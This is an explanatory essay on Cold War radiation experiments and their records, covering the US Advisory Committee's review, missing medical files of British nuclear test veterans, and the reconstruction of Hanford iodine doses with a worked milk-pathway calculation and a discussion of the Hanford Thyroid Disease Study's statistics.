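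Since about 1950, the government had rarely classified the existence of research on human subjects, and scientists published much of it in journals. But decades of denials had made the worst accounts easy to believe, and even careful outlets made mistakes. In *Clinton Apologizes for Cold War's Radiation Experiments*, the American Institute of Physics wrongly called all of the nearly 4,000 experiments "previously classified". It also wrote that boys at the Fernald State School in Massachusetts had eaten oatmeal containing plutonium, when the researchers had used small amounts of radioactive iron and calcium.

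The committee found that agencies could still do secret research on people in 1995, under some conditions without the subjects' informed consent.

### From 13 deliberate releases to several hundred

In late 1993 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, listed 13 deliberate radiation releases, and the White House copied the list into the committee's charter. The list included two tests at Oak Ridge, six at the Army's Dugway site in Utah, four at Los Alamos in 1950, and the Green Run at Hanford in December 1949, in which the AEC and the Air Force released radioactive gases to test whether instruments could detect them. By the time the committee finished, the known total had risen to several hundred.

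The auditors had found most of the programmes but greatly underestimated their size, so most of the increase came from programmes already on their list. The Los Angeles Times' *Coming Clean After Decades of Dirty Science* noted that the government did not fully disclose some 250 releases near Pueblo lands in New Mexico until 1994. These came from a long series of bomb experiments at Los Alamos, for which the auditors had listed only four releases. At Dugway, where the Army was testing radioactive weapons, the number of known releases rose from six to dozens.

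The auditors had also left out some releases that were already public. Markey's subcommittee had described seven deliberate releases of radioactive iodine in Idaho between 1963 and 1965. In one, seven people drank milk from cows that had grazed on the contaminated pasture. The auditors may have omitted these releases because the DOE had filed them as human experiments, but the omission shows how easily one office can overlook what another has published.

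The agencies usually made these releases to test weapons, equipment or the way radioactive material spreads, not to study people. Where scientists had estimated the doses by 1995, the committee thought the releases alone were unlikely to have directly harmed members of the public. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) opens with the committee's judgement that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. That is plausible for the releases, but it can't be true of the uranium miners who died from what they breathed in the mines.

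### Objections and the members' replies

Many people who had testified wanted more than the committee gave them. The *Los Angeles Times* predicted that the committee's draft recommendations would not satisfy exposed miners, veterans or their survivors. The final recommendations for federal compensation of experimental subjects covered only about 30 people in three studies, according to the American Institute of Physics.

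The committee members replied that they had neither the staff nor the mandate to investigate each case. They could not find and read the medical records of so many people, so they could not decide who had been injured. This limit matters most for cancer patients who received whole-body irradiation. Some had symptoms of radiation sickness and died soon after treatment, but they were already seriously ill, so only their individual histories could show whether the radiation had shortened their lives.

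The committee was limited, but it also chose to focus on research that could not have helped the subjects, because the ethical issues were clearer there. It acknowledged that experimental treatments often carried considerable risks and had probably harmed some patients unnecessarily. Yet it made no recommendation on remedies for these patients and left that work to others. They may well have suffered more than the people in tracer studies, which were easier to condemn.

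The second objection concerns blame. The committee judged officials and researchers blameworthy for failing to protect subjects who could not benefit, and less blameworthy where there was some hope of benefit. For the plutonium injections, it held the agencies, their responsible officials and the doctors accountable as groups, but did not judge each individual. Buchanan (2017), a philosopher who had worked for the committee as a consultant, reports in *The controversy over retrospective moral judgment* that members disagreed throughout about whether the report should judge individuals.

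The committee had good reasons to be cautious about judging individuals. Doing so requires evidence about what each person knew and could have done, and the records were usually too thin. Many of those involved could no longer answer. But the plutonium records are unusually full. The committee could report, for example, that Shields Warren, the head of the AEC's biology and medicine division, approved the Confidential classification of the 1950 report. It could have judged at least a few such decisions fairly, though it did publish enough for readers to judge them themselves.

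Members also disagreed about apologising to people who had been wronged but not physically harmed. Everyone agreed that using someone without consent is wrong even if no injury follows, and that the Fernald boys deserved an apology. But three members opposed recommending apologies for similar experiments. Between them, they worried that an apology to some groups would offend those it left out, that an apology to everybody would mean little, and that nobody could write fair criteria when most records of consent were missing. The majority answered that the government owes an apology wherever the facts are clear, and that doubt about other cases is no reason to withhold it. ACHRE describes both sides as struggling with the same gaps in the files. I think the majority had the better argument, because otherwise an agency could avoid apologising by keeping poor records.

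### How independent the review was

The committee's greatest strength was its access to evidence. The president ordered agencies to open their files to it, including those still secret, which was access that neither Markey's staff nor Welsome had been able to demand. But the committee relied on agencies to search for many of the papers, and it could not always check their answers. The CIA, for instance, had destroyed the files of MKULTRA, a programme of experiments on unwitting people, and concluded from what was left that the programme had never used radiation on anyone. The committee could hardly test that conclusion.

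The committee was more independent of the programme in practice than its formal arrangements suggested. The DOE funded it, and it delivered its report to the heads of the agencies it was investigating. But those officials had not run the experiments, and O'Leary had pressed for exposure of the experiments. The members wrote that they had made all their decisions themselves, and their criticism of the AEC supports this. Their professions may have influenced them more subtly. Three of the 14 were specialists in radiation oncology or nuclear medicine, fields that had grown out of the research under review. It would have been difficult to judge the doses without their knowledge, but a critic could reasonably ask whether they were inclined to judge the medical benefits generously.

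The committee met in public, published a 925-page report in October 1995, and left its papers available for others to check its work.

The committee's findings came 21 to 51 years after the events, much too late to protect the plutonium patients. They were more useful to people who had taken part in experiments as children, a group the committee had chosen to study partly because many of them were probably still alive. To examine current research, the members also reviewed 125 randomly chosen federally funded projects and interviewed almost 1,900 hospital outpatients. They found that some consent forms gave too little information or could mislead people about how taking part would affect their lives, and that some seriously ill patients had unrealistic hopes of benefit. These findings came early enough for hospitals to correct the forms before more patients signed them.

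## Lost records in the United States and Britain

The Advisory Committee could judge only what was in the records it could find, and its American files had large gaps. Thirty years later, Britain's Ministry of Defence found similar gaps when it looked for the medical records of men who had attended its nuclear tests.

A later reviewer may be unable to obtain a record for five reasons. Perhaps nobody ever made it. An office may have thrown it out on schedule, as offices do with most papers after a few years, or someone may have destroyed it to stop others from reading it. It may be in a store that the catalogue doesn't cover, so an honest search finds nothing. Or officials may have it and say they don't. A person asking for the record gets much the same answer in each case, but an uncatalogued or denied record can still turn up, and routine disposal is no evidence of bad faith.

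### What American agencies had lost by 1995

The most serious American loss was probably the files of the AEC's Intelligence Division. According to *The Records of Our Past*, a chapter of ACHRE's final report, officials purged all of them, in the 1970s and as late as 1989. The files probably covered deliberate releases of radioactive material, research the AEC did for other agencies, and its secrecy practices. The DOE also had only fragments of the records from the AEC branches that decided which human experiments to declassify.

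The clearest case of deliberate destruction came in 1973, when CIA staff destroyed most of the agency's MKULTRA files on the orders of its director, Richard Helms. The CIA also couldn't find any record of its part in the secret Pentagon panels that discussed human experiments in the mid-twentieth century.

The Department of Veterans Affairs found fragmentary evidence that officials had kept "confidential" files in case veterans claimed compensation for radiation injuries. The Defense Department and the AEC had evidently taken part, but none of the agencies could determine what the files had contained or who had been allowed to use them. The Department of Health and Human Services could confirm that it had done secret research for the military, but not what the research was.

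Logs of destroyed documents might have settled many of these questions, but agencies had often lost or destroyed the logs too, even those for secret papers. Without a log, nobody can tell whether a missing file was destroyed on schedule, destroyed on someone's orders, or misfiled.

ACHRE warned readers not to assume the worst. It thought the routine disposal of old records under federal law explained the great majority of losses. All of the losses happened before the committee was appointed, most of them many years before. Routine disposal is a sensible starting point, but it can't be assumed to explain the loss of any particular file. The last purge of the Intelligence Division's papers came three years after Markey's subcommittee published its report on human experiments. Nothing suggests a connection, but without the logs nobody can rule one out.

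### What doctors measured at the British tests

Britain exploded 21 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between October 1952 and September 1958, in Australia and at islands in the Pacific. Smaller experiments with radioactive materials continued at Maralinga in South Australia until 1963, and the range closed in 1967. The Ministry of Defence puts the number of participants at more than 22,000, while other accounts say 25,000. Most of the difference comes from the Royal Air Force, which has identified 8,443 of its people by name but thinks about 10,000 took part.

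Many veterans believe that the nuclear tests caused their cancers and other illnesses, as well as illnesses in their children. They have long asked for the results of blood and urine tests, which they think would prove their exposure. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads and whose predecessor ran the scientific side of the nuclear tests, describes the monitoring in its *Nuclear Test Veterans Records Exercise Phase 1 Report*. The main safeguard was the film badge, a piece of photographic film that darkens when radiation strikes it. Many men also had a blood count, which measures the numbers of different blood cells, as part of a medical examination before they deployed.

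A blood count changes visibly after the very high radiation doses that cause radiation sickness, but AWE points out that it has no useful relation to low doses, so a missing normal count would prove little either way. A urine test can be more informative because it can detect radioactive material that someone has breathed in or swallowed, which a badge can easily miss. But AWE found only isolated cases of urine testing. After the first British test, Operation Hurricane, doctors examined men who had walked around a contaminated island without respirators and found radioactivity in their urine. An Australian royal commission reported in the 1980s that the levels were well below the limits of the time.

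Officials also wanted blood counts for legal reasons. *Inside the MOD's Nuclear Test Records Disaster*, an analysis by the veterans' main campaign group, LABRATS, quotes a July 1958 letter from Roy Pilgrim of the weapons establishment. Pilgrim wanted to keep men with low counts away from the tests and wrote that the main concern was "to avoid subsequent claims and legal battles". Senior RAF doctors disagreed, calling counts done under service conditions scientifically worthless and "immoral".

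When the ministry published its findings, Boniface (2026) treated them as a confession in *Ministry of Defence (MoD) finally admits ‘extensive’ human radiation experiments*, a report for the *Mirror*. AWE uses the word "extensive" to describe blood testing, most of which took place before the men were exposed. Screening people and preparing a defence against lawsuits is not the same as experimenting on them. An episode in 1953 comes closer to an experiment. An RAF aircraft flew through the mushroom cloud of a test to collect samples, and doctors tested the crew's blood and urine before and after the flight. They reported no change in the blood and no sign that the men had taken in radioactive material.

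### Results that nobody recorded, filed or kept

In 2024, after years of pressure from veterans and newspapers, the ministry promised a search, and it published the results in July 2026. The historians of the three armed services and AWE each searched their own organisation's records. They had few people. The Navy's core team was equivalent to about three full-time staff, and two of the teams waited until September 2025 for permission to open medical files.

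| Group | People in the search | Medical files examined | Files showing blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Navy and Royal Marines | 385 | 270 | 20 |
| RAF | 316 | 65 | 34 |
| Weapons establishment civilians | 815 | 129 | 126 |

These rows are not directly comparable. The civilians' files show so many tests mainly because the establishment tested people who worked with radiation in Britain. The RAF deliberately chose many men from two units whose members should all have had counts. Only 25 of the 65 RAF files came from such units, although LABRATS describes all 65 that way. Sixteen of the 25 contained a count, and five of those 16 had counts only from later years.

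*Blood and Urine Monitoring Arrangements for British Army Participants in Nuclear Tests*, by the Army Historical Branch, extrapolates from a sample of 350 soldiers to all 7,000 or so. It estimates that 2,362 should have had a blood count and that 1,012 did. No policy required a count for most of the other soldiers, so their records were probably never made. These men largely served at Christmas Island in Operation Grapple, the big hydrogen bomb series. Another 230 soldiers sailed for Operation Hurricane before the order for counts arrived.

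Some doctors took blood counts but did not file them. RAF orders for people working with radioactive sources did not tell medical officers to put the results in a man's medical file until April 1958, and the order that replaced the 1958 one in 1963 left the instruction out again. The Air Historical Branch's *The Nuclear Test Veteran Record Discovery Exercise* describes one file with a note that its subject had worked with radioactive substances for 15 years and had many blood counts, all normal, but the file contains none of those counts. The Royal Navy's *Nuclear Test Veterans Medical Testing* reports that journals by ships' doctors show they took counts at Hurricane, yet only about one in 13 of the medical files the Navy examined contained a count from any test.

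Routine disposal removed many more records. War Office rules of 1959 required outpatient papers to be kept for only six years, so a clerk following them could have thrown away a blood count from Hurricane long before anyone sued. The Navy found that the medical files of at least 47 of the people it looked up had been destroyed under ordinary disposal rules. LABRATS adds that ten of those files were destroyed in 2025, during the search, and that the ministry's top civil servant halted all such destruction that November. The RAF lost six files from its sample by mistake in 2023. LABRATS blames placeholder birth dates such as 1800, which made the computer system treat the files as more than a century old.

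Some dose records were also lost. An official historian found badge readings for only 994 of the 13,950 people at Grapple, or one in 14. This figure undercounts the men who were monitored, because some lists of men who wore badges but had no recorded dose were destroyed. Without those lists, a later reviewer can't tell these men apart from men who never had a badge.

There is less evidence that anyone destroyed British records to hide something. LABRATS cites an order of November 1957 to burn unneeded classified papers, with an officer watching, before leaving Christmas Island. This destruction was deliberate, but burning is also a normal way to dispose of secret papers. In 2010 a defence scientist told the ministry's claims staff about anecdotal reports, from one current and one former AWE employee, that records had been destroyed in the early 1980s. The timing is suspicious because the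 veterans' campaign was growing then, but the reports are second-hand and do not identify the records.

### How a pension claim could cost a man his file

When a veteran claimed a war pension, pensions staff sent for his original medical file, and for decades they often kept it. An official health study reported in 1988 that the practice had apparently ended in 1976, but the Army Historical Branch found cases from the 1990s. In one, a soldier who had been at Maralinga claimed for deafness from tank guns. He got his pension, and the office that paid it kept his file. It also kept the files of other veterans who had never been near a bomb test.

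The Army's historians estimate that this happened to 484 of the soldiers whose blood counts are missing. The estimate is based on only about 24 men in the sample and could easily be wrong by nearly 200 in either direction. This explanation and the early sailing for Hurricane together still leave some 640 missing counts unexplained.

The missing files did the most harm to the people who most needed them as evidence. Under the UK government's war pension rules, if a veteran claims within seven years of leaving the forces, the ministry must show beyond reasonable doubt that service played no part in his illness. After seven years, he must produce reliable evidence that raises a reasonable doubt. Most test veterans claimed later than that, and a man making a second claim or an appeal might find that his file had been removed from the archive for his first claim. The missing files could also mislead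 researchers. People who claim pensions are probably sicker than average, so a study of only the remaining files would make the veterans look healthier than they were.

A soldier who had been at Hurricane claimed a pension for cancer in 2006, and his surviving dose record helped his case. The record, which AWE still held, showed 3.45 roentgens in two days, more than ten years' worth of natural radiation. The ministry accepted that radiation could have caused the cancer and paid.

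### Files outside the catalogue

In November 2025, with its first report almost due, the Royal Navy's team learned of a set of files called Restricted Collations. The storage contractor knew about them, but they were not in the catalogue the team had been using. The Office for Veterans' Affairs, which coordinated the search, later said that none of the Navy's collations contained anything relevant, which is hard to reconcile with the Navy's report. The team had asked for the medical journals of all the ships at the tests and received seven, which proved valuable. It thought the others were probably in a Restricted Collation it could not open.

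The largest uncatalogued collection the search found, and the one that attracted the most attention, was in a warehouse in Swadlincote, Derbyshire. It held up to 50,000 paper files on past exposure to radiation. A brief check turned up the medical records of at least one test veteran, but nobody examined the rest. Boniface (2026), in *Nuclear test veterans’ medical records were gathered by secret government lab*, linked the collection to Porton Down, the defence laboratory best known for research on chemical and biological weapons. The link seems to rest mainly on the collection's title, which contains the initials of the organisation that runs the laboratory. The files may be ordinary dose records for defence workers, few of them test veterans.

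A private contractor stored the paper collection, AWE was responsible for it, and the ministry's administrative arm had to approve any search. John Morris, a veteran who was 88 when the story appeared, complained that the ministry "hasn't given itself permission to search it". The ministry replied that further collections may emerge in any exercise involving records over 70 years old, and that this one did not change the review's findings.

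Veterans could also miss records that were correctly filed. A man who asked for his "service record" did not receive his medical records, which he had to request separately. The Army's historians think some veterans wrongly concluded that their medical files no longer existed and became more suspicious as a result.

### What ministers told Parliament

In 2018 Tobias Ellwood, then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the ministry had been unable to find any information about blood testing at the nuclear tests. In September 2026 he said that he had "inadvertently misled" Parliament, according to ABC News' *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry into Cold* (2026), an Associated Press story. In a BBC interview, he called the affair "an absolute cover-up" and accused officials of trying to delay the records until the surviving veterans had died, according to Wilson's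 *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans’ records, ex-minister claims* (2026).

Ellwood's 2018 statement was wrong. By then the ministry had had a searchable collection of these papers for ten years. Between 2006 and 2008, AWE built a database called Merlin at the ministry's request so that government lawyers could find documents for a lawsuit by veterans. It contains more than 28,000 records. In 2023, after requests under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, AWE searched Merlin for "blood" and "urine" and listed the titles of 151 records. Andrew Murrison (2024), another defence minister, published the list the following May.

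This does not prove that anybody lied. The officials who briefed Ellwood may not have searched Merlin, or may have thought the question was about individual men's results. The ministry says that its review processed more than 100,000 items and "found no evidence of deliberate concealment", and that it published the findings in full. But the historians' instructions were to find out what tests took place, where doctors recorded the results and what happened to them, not to establish who had told ministers what. The review's failure to find concealment is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

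In 2014 AWE staff reviewed the evidence of fallout on Christmas Island (now Kiritimati), where veterans had insisted for years that rain fell after the explosions. University of South Wales' *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests* describes the review as top secret and notes that it contained new evidence of contaminated fish. The review became public only in March 2026. Louise Sandher-Jones (2026), the veterans minister, told Parliament that she had first heard of this "unfinished draft document" the previous December. American officials had described Brookhaven's accident study in similar terms. A draft may contain mistakes but can still be relevant evidence in court.

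Much more is now open. According to Sandher-Jones (2026), in *Veterans*, the public could read over 19,300 records from Merlin at the National Archives by April 2026. Roughly 9,000 were still unavailable to the public.

### What studies of the veterans' health have found

The health evidence is less alarming than the history of the records might suggest. In 1988 the National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB), then the government's adviser on radiation, compared test participants with a control group. Some cancers were more common among the participants, but chiefly because the controls had extraordinarily low rates. The ministry commissioned a longer follow-up and, in the meantime, normally awarded pensions for leukaemia based on the first study. NRPB's *Mortality and cancer incidence 1952 to 1998* later found similar overall rates of death and cancer in the two groups, though it could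 not rule out a small extra risk of leukaemia.

IMEG, a group of medical experts who advise the ministry on compensation, reviewed the evidence. Its *Policy Statement on Claims for Ionising Radiation Related Conditions* (2017) concludes that the evidence does not support the view that people at the tests were routinely exposed to harmful radiation.

Brunel University ran the first study to collect and analyse blood from British test veterans and their families (Anderson, *UK Nuclear Test Veterans*, 2026). The researchers found no evidence of increased genetic damage in the veterans' children (Chatham House, *The long ‘fight for justice’ of Britain’s nuclear test veterans*, 2025), but many families still attribute their children's disorders to the tests.

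AWE thinks only a minority of participants ever received a measurable dose, so these results, averaged over more than 20,000 people, might not show real harm to a few hundred who flew through clouds or worked on contaminated ground. Researchers would need to identify those people and study them separately, but the gaps in the dose records make this difficult.

### The independent panel

On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an independent panel led by James Jones, the bishop who had chaired the inquiry into the Hillsborough disaster, a 1989 football stadium crush that killed 97 people. The panel will oversee the disclosure of documents and examine the effects of the tests on veterans and their descendants. The government plans to settle its membership by the end of 2026 and its terms of reference by January. An interim report is due by October 2027, the 75th anniversary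 of Operation Hurricane.

The panel will not report to the Ministry of Defence, which answers one obvious objection to the ministry's review. Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, will sponsor it from the prime minister's department. But it is a non-statutory inquiry, so like the American committee, it has no power of its own to compel witnesses or documents. A bill before Parliament will require officials to be candid with such inquiries, and Burnham expects them to behave as if it had already passed (Prime Minister's Office, *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long*, 2026). Jonathan Hogg, a historian at the University of Liverpool who has worked with the veterans, told the BBC that important information "is still being held back" (Harper and Coleman, *Nuclear test veterans investigation 'a watershed moment'*, 2026).

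Burnham (2026) also made the panel's work slightly harder when he told Parliament, in *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans*, that it was "a fact" that the veterans had suffered cancers and other illnesses at far above the normal rate, and that these problems had passed down the generations. The published studies support neither claim. If the panel follows the evidence, it may have to tell the prime minister who appointed it, and the families it has promised to put first, that the tests did not cause many of these illnesses. The panel would be more convincing if it had first searched the boxes in Derbyshire, where John Morris still hopes to find his own file.

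## Estimating past radiation doses from released records

Hardly anybody measured the radiation doses of people who lived near the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, so these residents cannot look up their own results in the archives. Scientists have had to estimate the doses from surviving records and models, a method called dose reconstruction. They can use it to reach findings about harm from released records, but every step adds uncertainty.

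### The Hanford papers of 1986

In October 1983 the DOE restarted PUREX, an old Hanford plant that extracted plutonium from reactor fuel. Karen Dorn Steele, a Spokane reporter, began to investigate, as she recalls in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. In 1985 a farmer named Tom Bailie invited her to Mesa, a small town across the Columbia River from Hanford, where a couple had been marking cancers and early heart attacks on a map. Hanford's top radiation safety officer told her that the DOE had done no off-site studies and "wouldn't expect to see anything".

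Dorn Steele, a Spokane citizens' group and other newspapers pressed for Hanford's old monitoring records, many of them still classified, and the reporters used the Freedom of Information Act. In response, the DOE released 19,000 pages on the early years in February 1986, according to ACHRE, though Dorn Steele dates the release to March. Her newspaper added up the figures in the records and found that the plant had released nearly a million curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.) *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases* gives the official reconstruction's later total as 740,000 curies, so the newspaper's figure was about a third too high but of the right order of magnitude.

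Hanford's staff had worried about the iodine for decades. In 1946 the biologist Karl Herde posed as an Agriculture Department expert with a new instrument for judging the "health and vigor" of livestock. The instrument was a radiation detector, which he held over the animals' thyroids while two security agents kept the farmers talking.

### The Green Run

Reporters and residents who searched the 1986 papers found references to the Green Run, a deliberate release of radioactive material in December 1949. The fullest account is a 1950 report co-written by Jack Healy of Hanford's radiation safety staff. Officials declassified it in stages after public requests and questions from the Advisory Committee.

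The United States had just detected the first Soviet bomb test, and the Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. Its airborne instruments had detected nothing beyond two miles from the Hanford plant because the plant had cut its emissions. The Air Force, the AEC and General Electric therefore agreed to release more gas.

Early on 3 December, operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, although 90 to 100 days was common by then. After 16 days, or two half-lives, a quarter of the iodine-131 remains, about 600 times as much as after 90 days. The operators also left off the scrubbers, which normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust. ACHRE puts the release at roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131, compared with 15 curies in the Three Mile Island accident.

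The plan called for dry weather and for the gases to be strongly diluted before they reached the ground. Instead, the plume hung over the area for several days. Iodine on vegetation reached 400 times the concentration then thought safe for livestock over the long term, and so much settled on the monitoring equipment that staff had trouble distinguishing radioactivity in the landscape from contamination on their instruments. Healy later said that he had made the decision to go ahead and that he recalled no pressure from the Air Force. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk negligible but wrote that the safety staff would resist a repeat.

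The aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles away, but it is hard to say what the country gained from this. The Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work omit the Green Run, and a 1952 AEC report on intelligence methods mentions it only in a list of uses of a certain instrument. The government did not acknowledge the intelligence purpose until 1993, according to Mark Goodman, who studied the intentional releases.

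The Advisory Committee estimated that the Green Run would cause 0.04 cancer deaths among 30,000 exposed people, or about a 4 percent chance of a single death. The season probably reduced the doses, since most cows were eating stored feed in December. Hanford's routine operations were much more dangerous. Between 1944 and 1947 they released nearly 685,000 curies, more than 80 times as much as the Green Run, and cows grazed downwind every summer.

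### From the chimney to the thyroid

Analysts began the reconstruction by using the plant's records to estimate how much was released. The project's 1991 *Air pathway report* gave a figure within 20 percent of earlier published ones, but a year later the scientists were using one 1.7 times as large. Agreement with the older estimates was poor evidence of accuracy because all the estimates could have shared the same mistakes. Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*, a guide to a lawyer's papers, calls the final estimate of 740,000 curies a product of negotiation and extrapolation that a federal court treated as indisputable fact.

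The next step was to work out where the iodine went. A computer model combined the daily releases with weather records and calculated how much reached the ground at each point on a map of the region. The scientists ran it 100 times with different plausible inputs. They had to rely on modeling because Hanford made very few measurements of iodine-131 in the environment in the 1940s.

From the ground onwards, the calculation is a chain of multiplications. Ikenberry and Napier (1992), in *Scoping Calculation for Components of the Cow-Milk Dose Pathway*, set it out for a child who drinks milk from a family cow. In slightly simplified notation, the dose to the thyroid in a month is

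Dose = *D* × *P* × *W* × *C* × *M* × *V* × *F* × *T*

*D* is the iodine on each square metre of ground, equal to the amount released multiplied by the fraction that lands and stays there. The other factors convert *D* into a dose. The table shows the calculation for May 1945 at a heavily exposed spot in Franklin County, just east of Hanford, using values for fully grown pasture. A microcurie is a millionth of a curie.

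| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, iodine on the ground | 5.0 microcuries per square metre | 5.0 microcuries per square metre |
| *P*, ground area whose iodine ends up on a kilogram of dry grass | 1.94 square metres per kilogram | 9.7 microcuries per kilogram |
| *W*, allowance for wind and rain cleaning the grass | 0.63 | 6.1 microcuries per kilogram |
| *C*, grass the cow eats | 9 kilograms a day | 55 microcuries a day |
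| *M*, share of the cow's daily intake in each litre of milk | 0.0092 per litre | 0.51 microcuries per litre |
| *V*, milk the infant drinks | 1 litre a day | 0.51 microcuries a day |
| *F*, dose to an infant's thyroid | 15 rad per microcurie | 7.6 rad a day |
| *T*, days in the month | 30 | about 230 rad |

Two of these values come from short calculations. *P* is (1 − e^(−2.9 × 0.3))/0.3, where 0.3 is the dry weight of grass in kilograms per square metre and 2.9 measures how well grass catches falling particles. *W* is the share of the total loss rate that is due to radioactive decay. Iodine-131 decays by 8.6 percent a day and weather removes another 4.95 percent, so *W* is 8.6/(8.6 + 4.95).

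The cow's 9 kilograms of feed comes from a companion report and is probably too much grass for some months. The same assumptions would give about 700 rad for the five grazing months of 1945, but Ikenberry and Napier calculated 470 rad by varying the cow's diet and the pasture's growth month by month. Other feed, swallowed soil and the air the cow breathed raised the infant's total for the year to 530 rad.

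An adult on the same farm received only 32 rad. The calculation assumes that adults drank half as much milk, and a given intake of iodine produces about an eighth of the dose in an adult's much larger thyroid. The cow's diet mattered nearly as much as the drinker's age, so two children on neighbouring farms could have received very different doses from the same cloud. An infant whose family fed its cow hay all year received 39 or 71 rad, depending on the type of hay, because much of the iodine decayed while the hay was in storage.

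Scientists had checked this chain with people in the 1960s, in the Idaho test in which seven volunteers drank contaminated milk. They measured the iodine in the air, the grass, the milk and the volunteers' thyroids. The highest dose was 0.63 rad. The intentional releases caused much distrust, but they also supplied some of the knowledge needed to estimate the doses from earlier ones.

### How the uncertainties multiply

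None of the factors in the table is known exactly. In *Determination of Dose Distributions and Parameter Sensitivity*, Napier, Farris and Simpson studied how this uncertainty affects the estimated dose to the same infant, this time including vegetables, eggs and meat. They calculated the dose 500 times, each time drawing values for 20 factors at random from ranges they considered plausible. The median dose was 359 rad. One result in 20 was below 63 rad, and one in 20 was above 2,011 rad.

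The factors *M* and *F* caused about 80 percent of the spread. The scientists thought each had roughly a two in three chance of lying between half and twice its central value. If only one factor were this uncertain, the top of the range containing 90 percent of the results would be about 10 times the bottom. With two, it would be 25 times the bottom, rather than 100, because both are unlikely to be far too high or far too low at once. The variances of the logarithms add, so the spread on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of equally uncertain factors. The full simulation gave a ratio of 32. When Napier and colleagues fixed *M* and *F* at their average values, the range narrowed to 416 to 973 rad.

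The mean was 595 rad, well above the median, because a few very high results pulled it up. Officials can give a family very different numbers from the same calculation, depending on whether they report the mean or the median.

These early figures were also based on unusually unfavourable weather. A test that used all 100 runs of the weather model gave about half the dose. In the final results, published in 1996 as *Radiation doses from Hanford Site releases to the atmosphere and the Columbia River*, the median dose estimate for the most exposed child was 2.3 grays (230 rad), with a 90 percent range of 0.6 to 8.4 grays. For some children elsewhere in the region, the median was less than 0.0007 gray. The most exposed adults downriver, who ate local fish, received up to 0.015 sievert over 48 years, equal to several years of natural radiation. For many years, Hanford had given the public no figures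 or warning about the fish.

All these calculations assume that the scientists know what a child drank. No released document could show how accurately people remembered the milk and vegetables they had consumed. *Atmospheric Pathways*, the National Academies' review of the project, criticised the scientists for not estimating how unreliable these memories were, since this could be a major part of the total uncertainty.

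### Who controlled the work

The DOE ordered the dose reconstruction in 1986 and gave it to Pacific Northwest Laboratory, which Battelle ran. According to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*, Battelle was also one of the contractors that had overseen work at Hanford. From 1988 an independent panel under John Till directed the project and held public discussions about it. Funding then came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and by December 1992 Battelle's scientists were writing their reports under a CDC contract.

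The change was made because the department both produced plutonium and judged its dangers, an old conflict of interest made worse by the fact that it also held nearly all the evidence. *A Critical Review of the Department of Energy's Epidemiologic Research* reports that the first adequate study of weapons workers' health, begun in the mid-1960s, found signs of extra cancers, and that the outside researchers who conducted it were then refused further access to the data. In 1990 an advisory panel recommended that the energy secretary, James Watkins, hand long-term health research to the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department. The two departments signed an agreement that year.

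The transfer changed who paid and who decided, but Battelle still did the calculations. Few others knew the plant's records as well. This was a reasonable compromise as long as the panel could check the work. Outside scientists did find errors in it.

### The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study

To find out whether the releases had made anyone ill, which dose estimates alone don't show, CDC paid the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle to examine people who had been small children when the releases were highest. The researchers started with 5,199 births between 1940 and 1946 in seven counties, three heavily exposed and four with lower exposures. They examined about 3,440 people and could estimate doses for 3,190, using the Hanford reconstruction and interviews about where each person had lived and how much milk they had drunk as a child. The average dose was about 18 rad and the highest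 about 280.

Specialists felt each person's thyroid, scanned it with ultrasound and tested the person's blood, without knowing the dose. The researchers then checked whether disease was more common at higher doses. They did not rely on comparisons with the rest of the country, because an ultrasound survey finds many lumps and small cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed for years.

The final report of June 2002 found no link between dose and thyroid cancer, benign lumps, an underactive thyroid or any other thyroid disease. CDC's *HTDS Guide* concludes that any extra risk is "probably too small to observe" with the best methods available, but that the findings do not prove that the iodine harmed nobody.

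The 1999 draft had been less careful. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *errors found in hanford thyroid disease study* recounts how activists took a protest letter to the CDC after Owen Hoffman, a dose reconstruction specialist, helped them understand the statistics. They objected that the researchers had presented the result as conclusive and exaggerated the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect). Scott Davis, who led the study, defended its power, according to HealthDay's *No Cancer Link to Nuclear Site Found*.

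CDC asked for an independent opinion, and the National Academies' *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report* (2000) supported both sides in part. It praised the choice of participants and the medical examinations, but found that the researchers had understated the uncertainty of the doses and so probably overstated the study's statistical power. For 38 percent of participants, no parent or other relative was available to interview. Interviewers asked relatives of the other participants to recall a child's milk consumption from 40 to 50 years earlier, and about a quarter of these interviews were with someone other than the mother.

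The effect of such errors depends on their kind. Suppose a mother remembers two glasses a day when the child drank one. Mistakes of this kind, which statisticians call classical errors, put some low-dose children among the high-dose ones and the reverse, so the line relating disease to dose looks too flat. In the simplest case,

apparent slope = true slope × variance of true doses / (variance of true doses + variance of errors).

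If the errors vary as much as the true doses do, the apparent effect is only half the real one. If researchers instead assign the area's average milk consumption to every child without an interview, the true doses scatter around the assigned dose. This is called Berkson error, and it makes the result less precise but does not shrink the apparent effect if risk rises in proportion to dose. The draft's power calculation treated all the errors as Berkson errors, which was plainly wrong for milk consumption recalled in interviews.

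A third kind of error affects everyone's estimated dose in the same way. The National Academies noted that the study's figure for how much iodine passes into milk was about twice as high as in other studies. If it was too high by that much, so were all the estimated doses from milk, and the study had less statistical power than the researchers believed. The reviewers also noted that thyroid disease was more common in the less exposed counties, possibly for reasons unrelated to Hanford. This difference could hide a real effect of the iodine.

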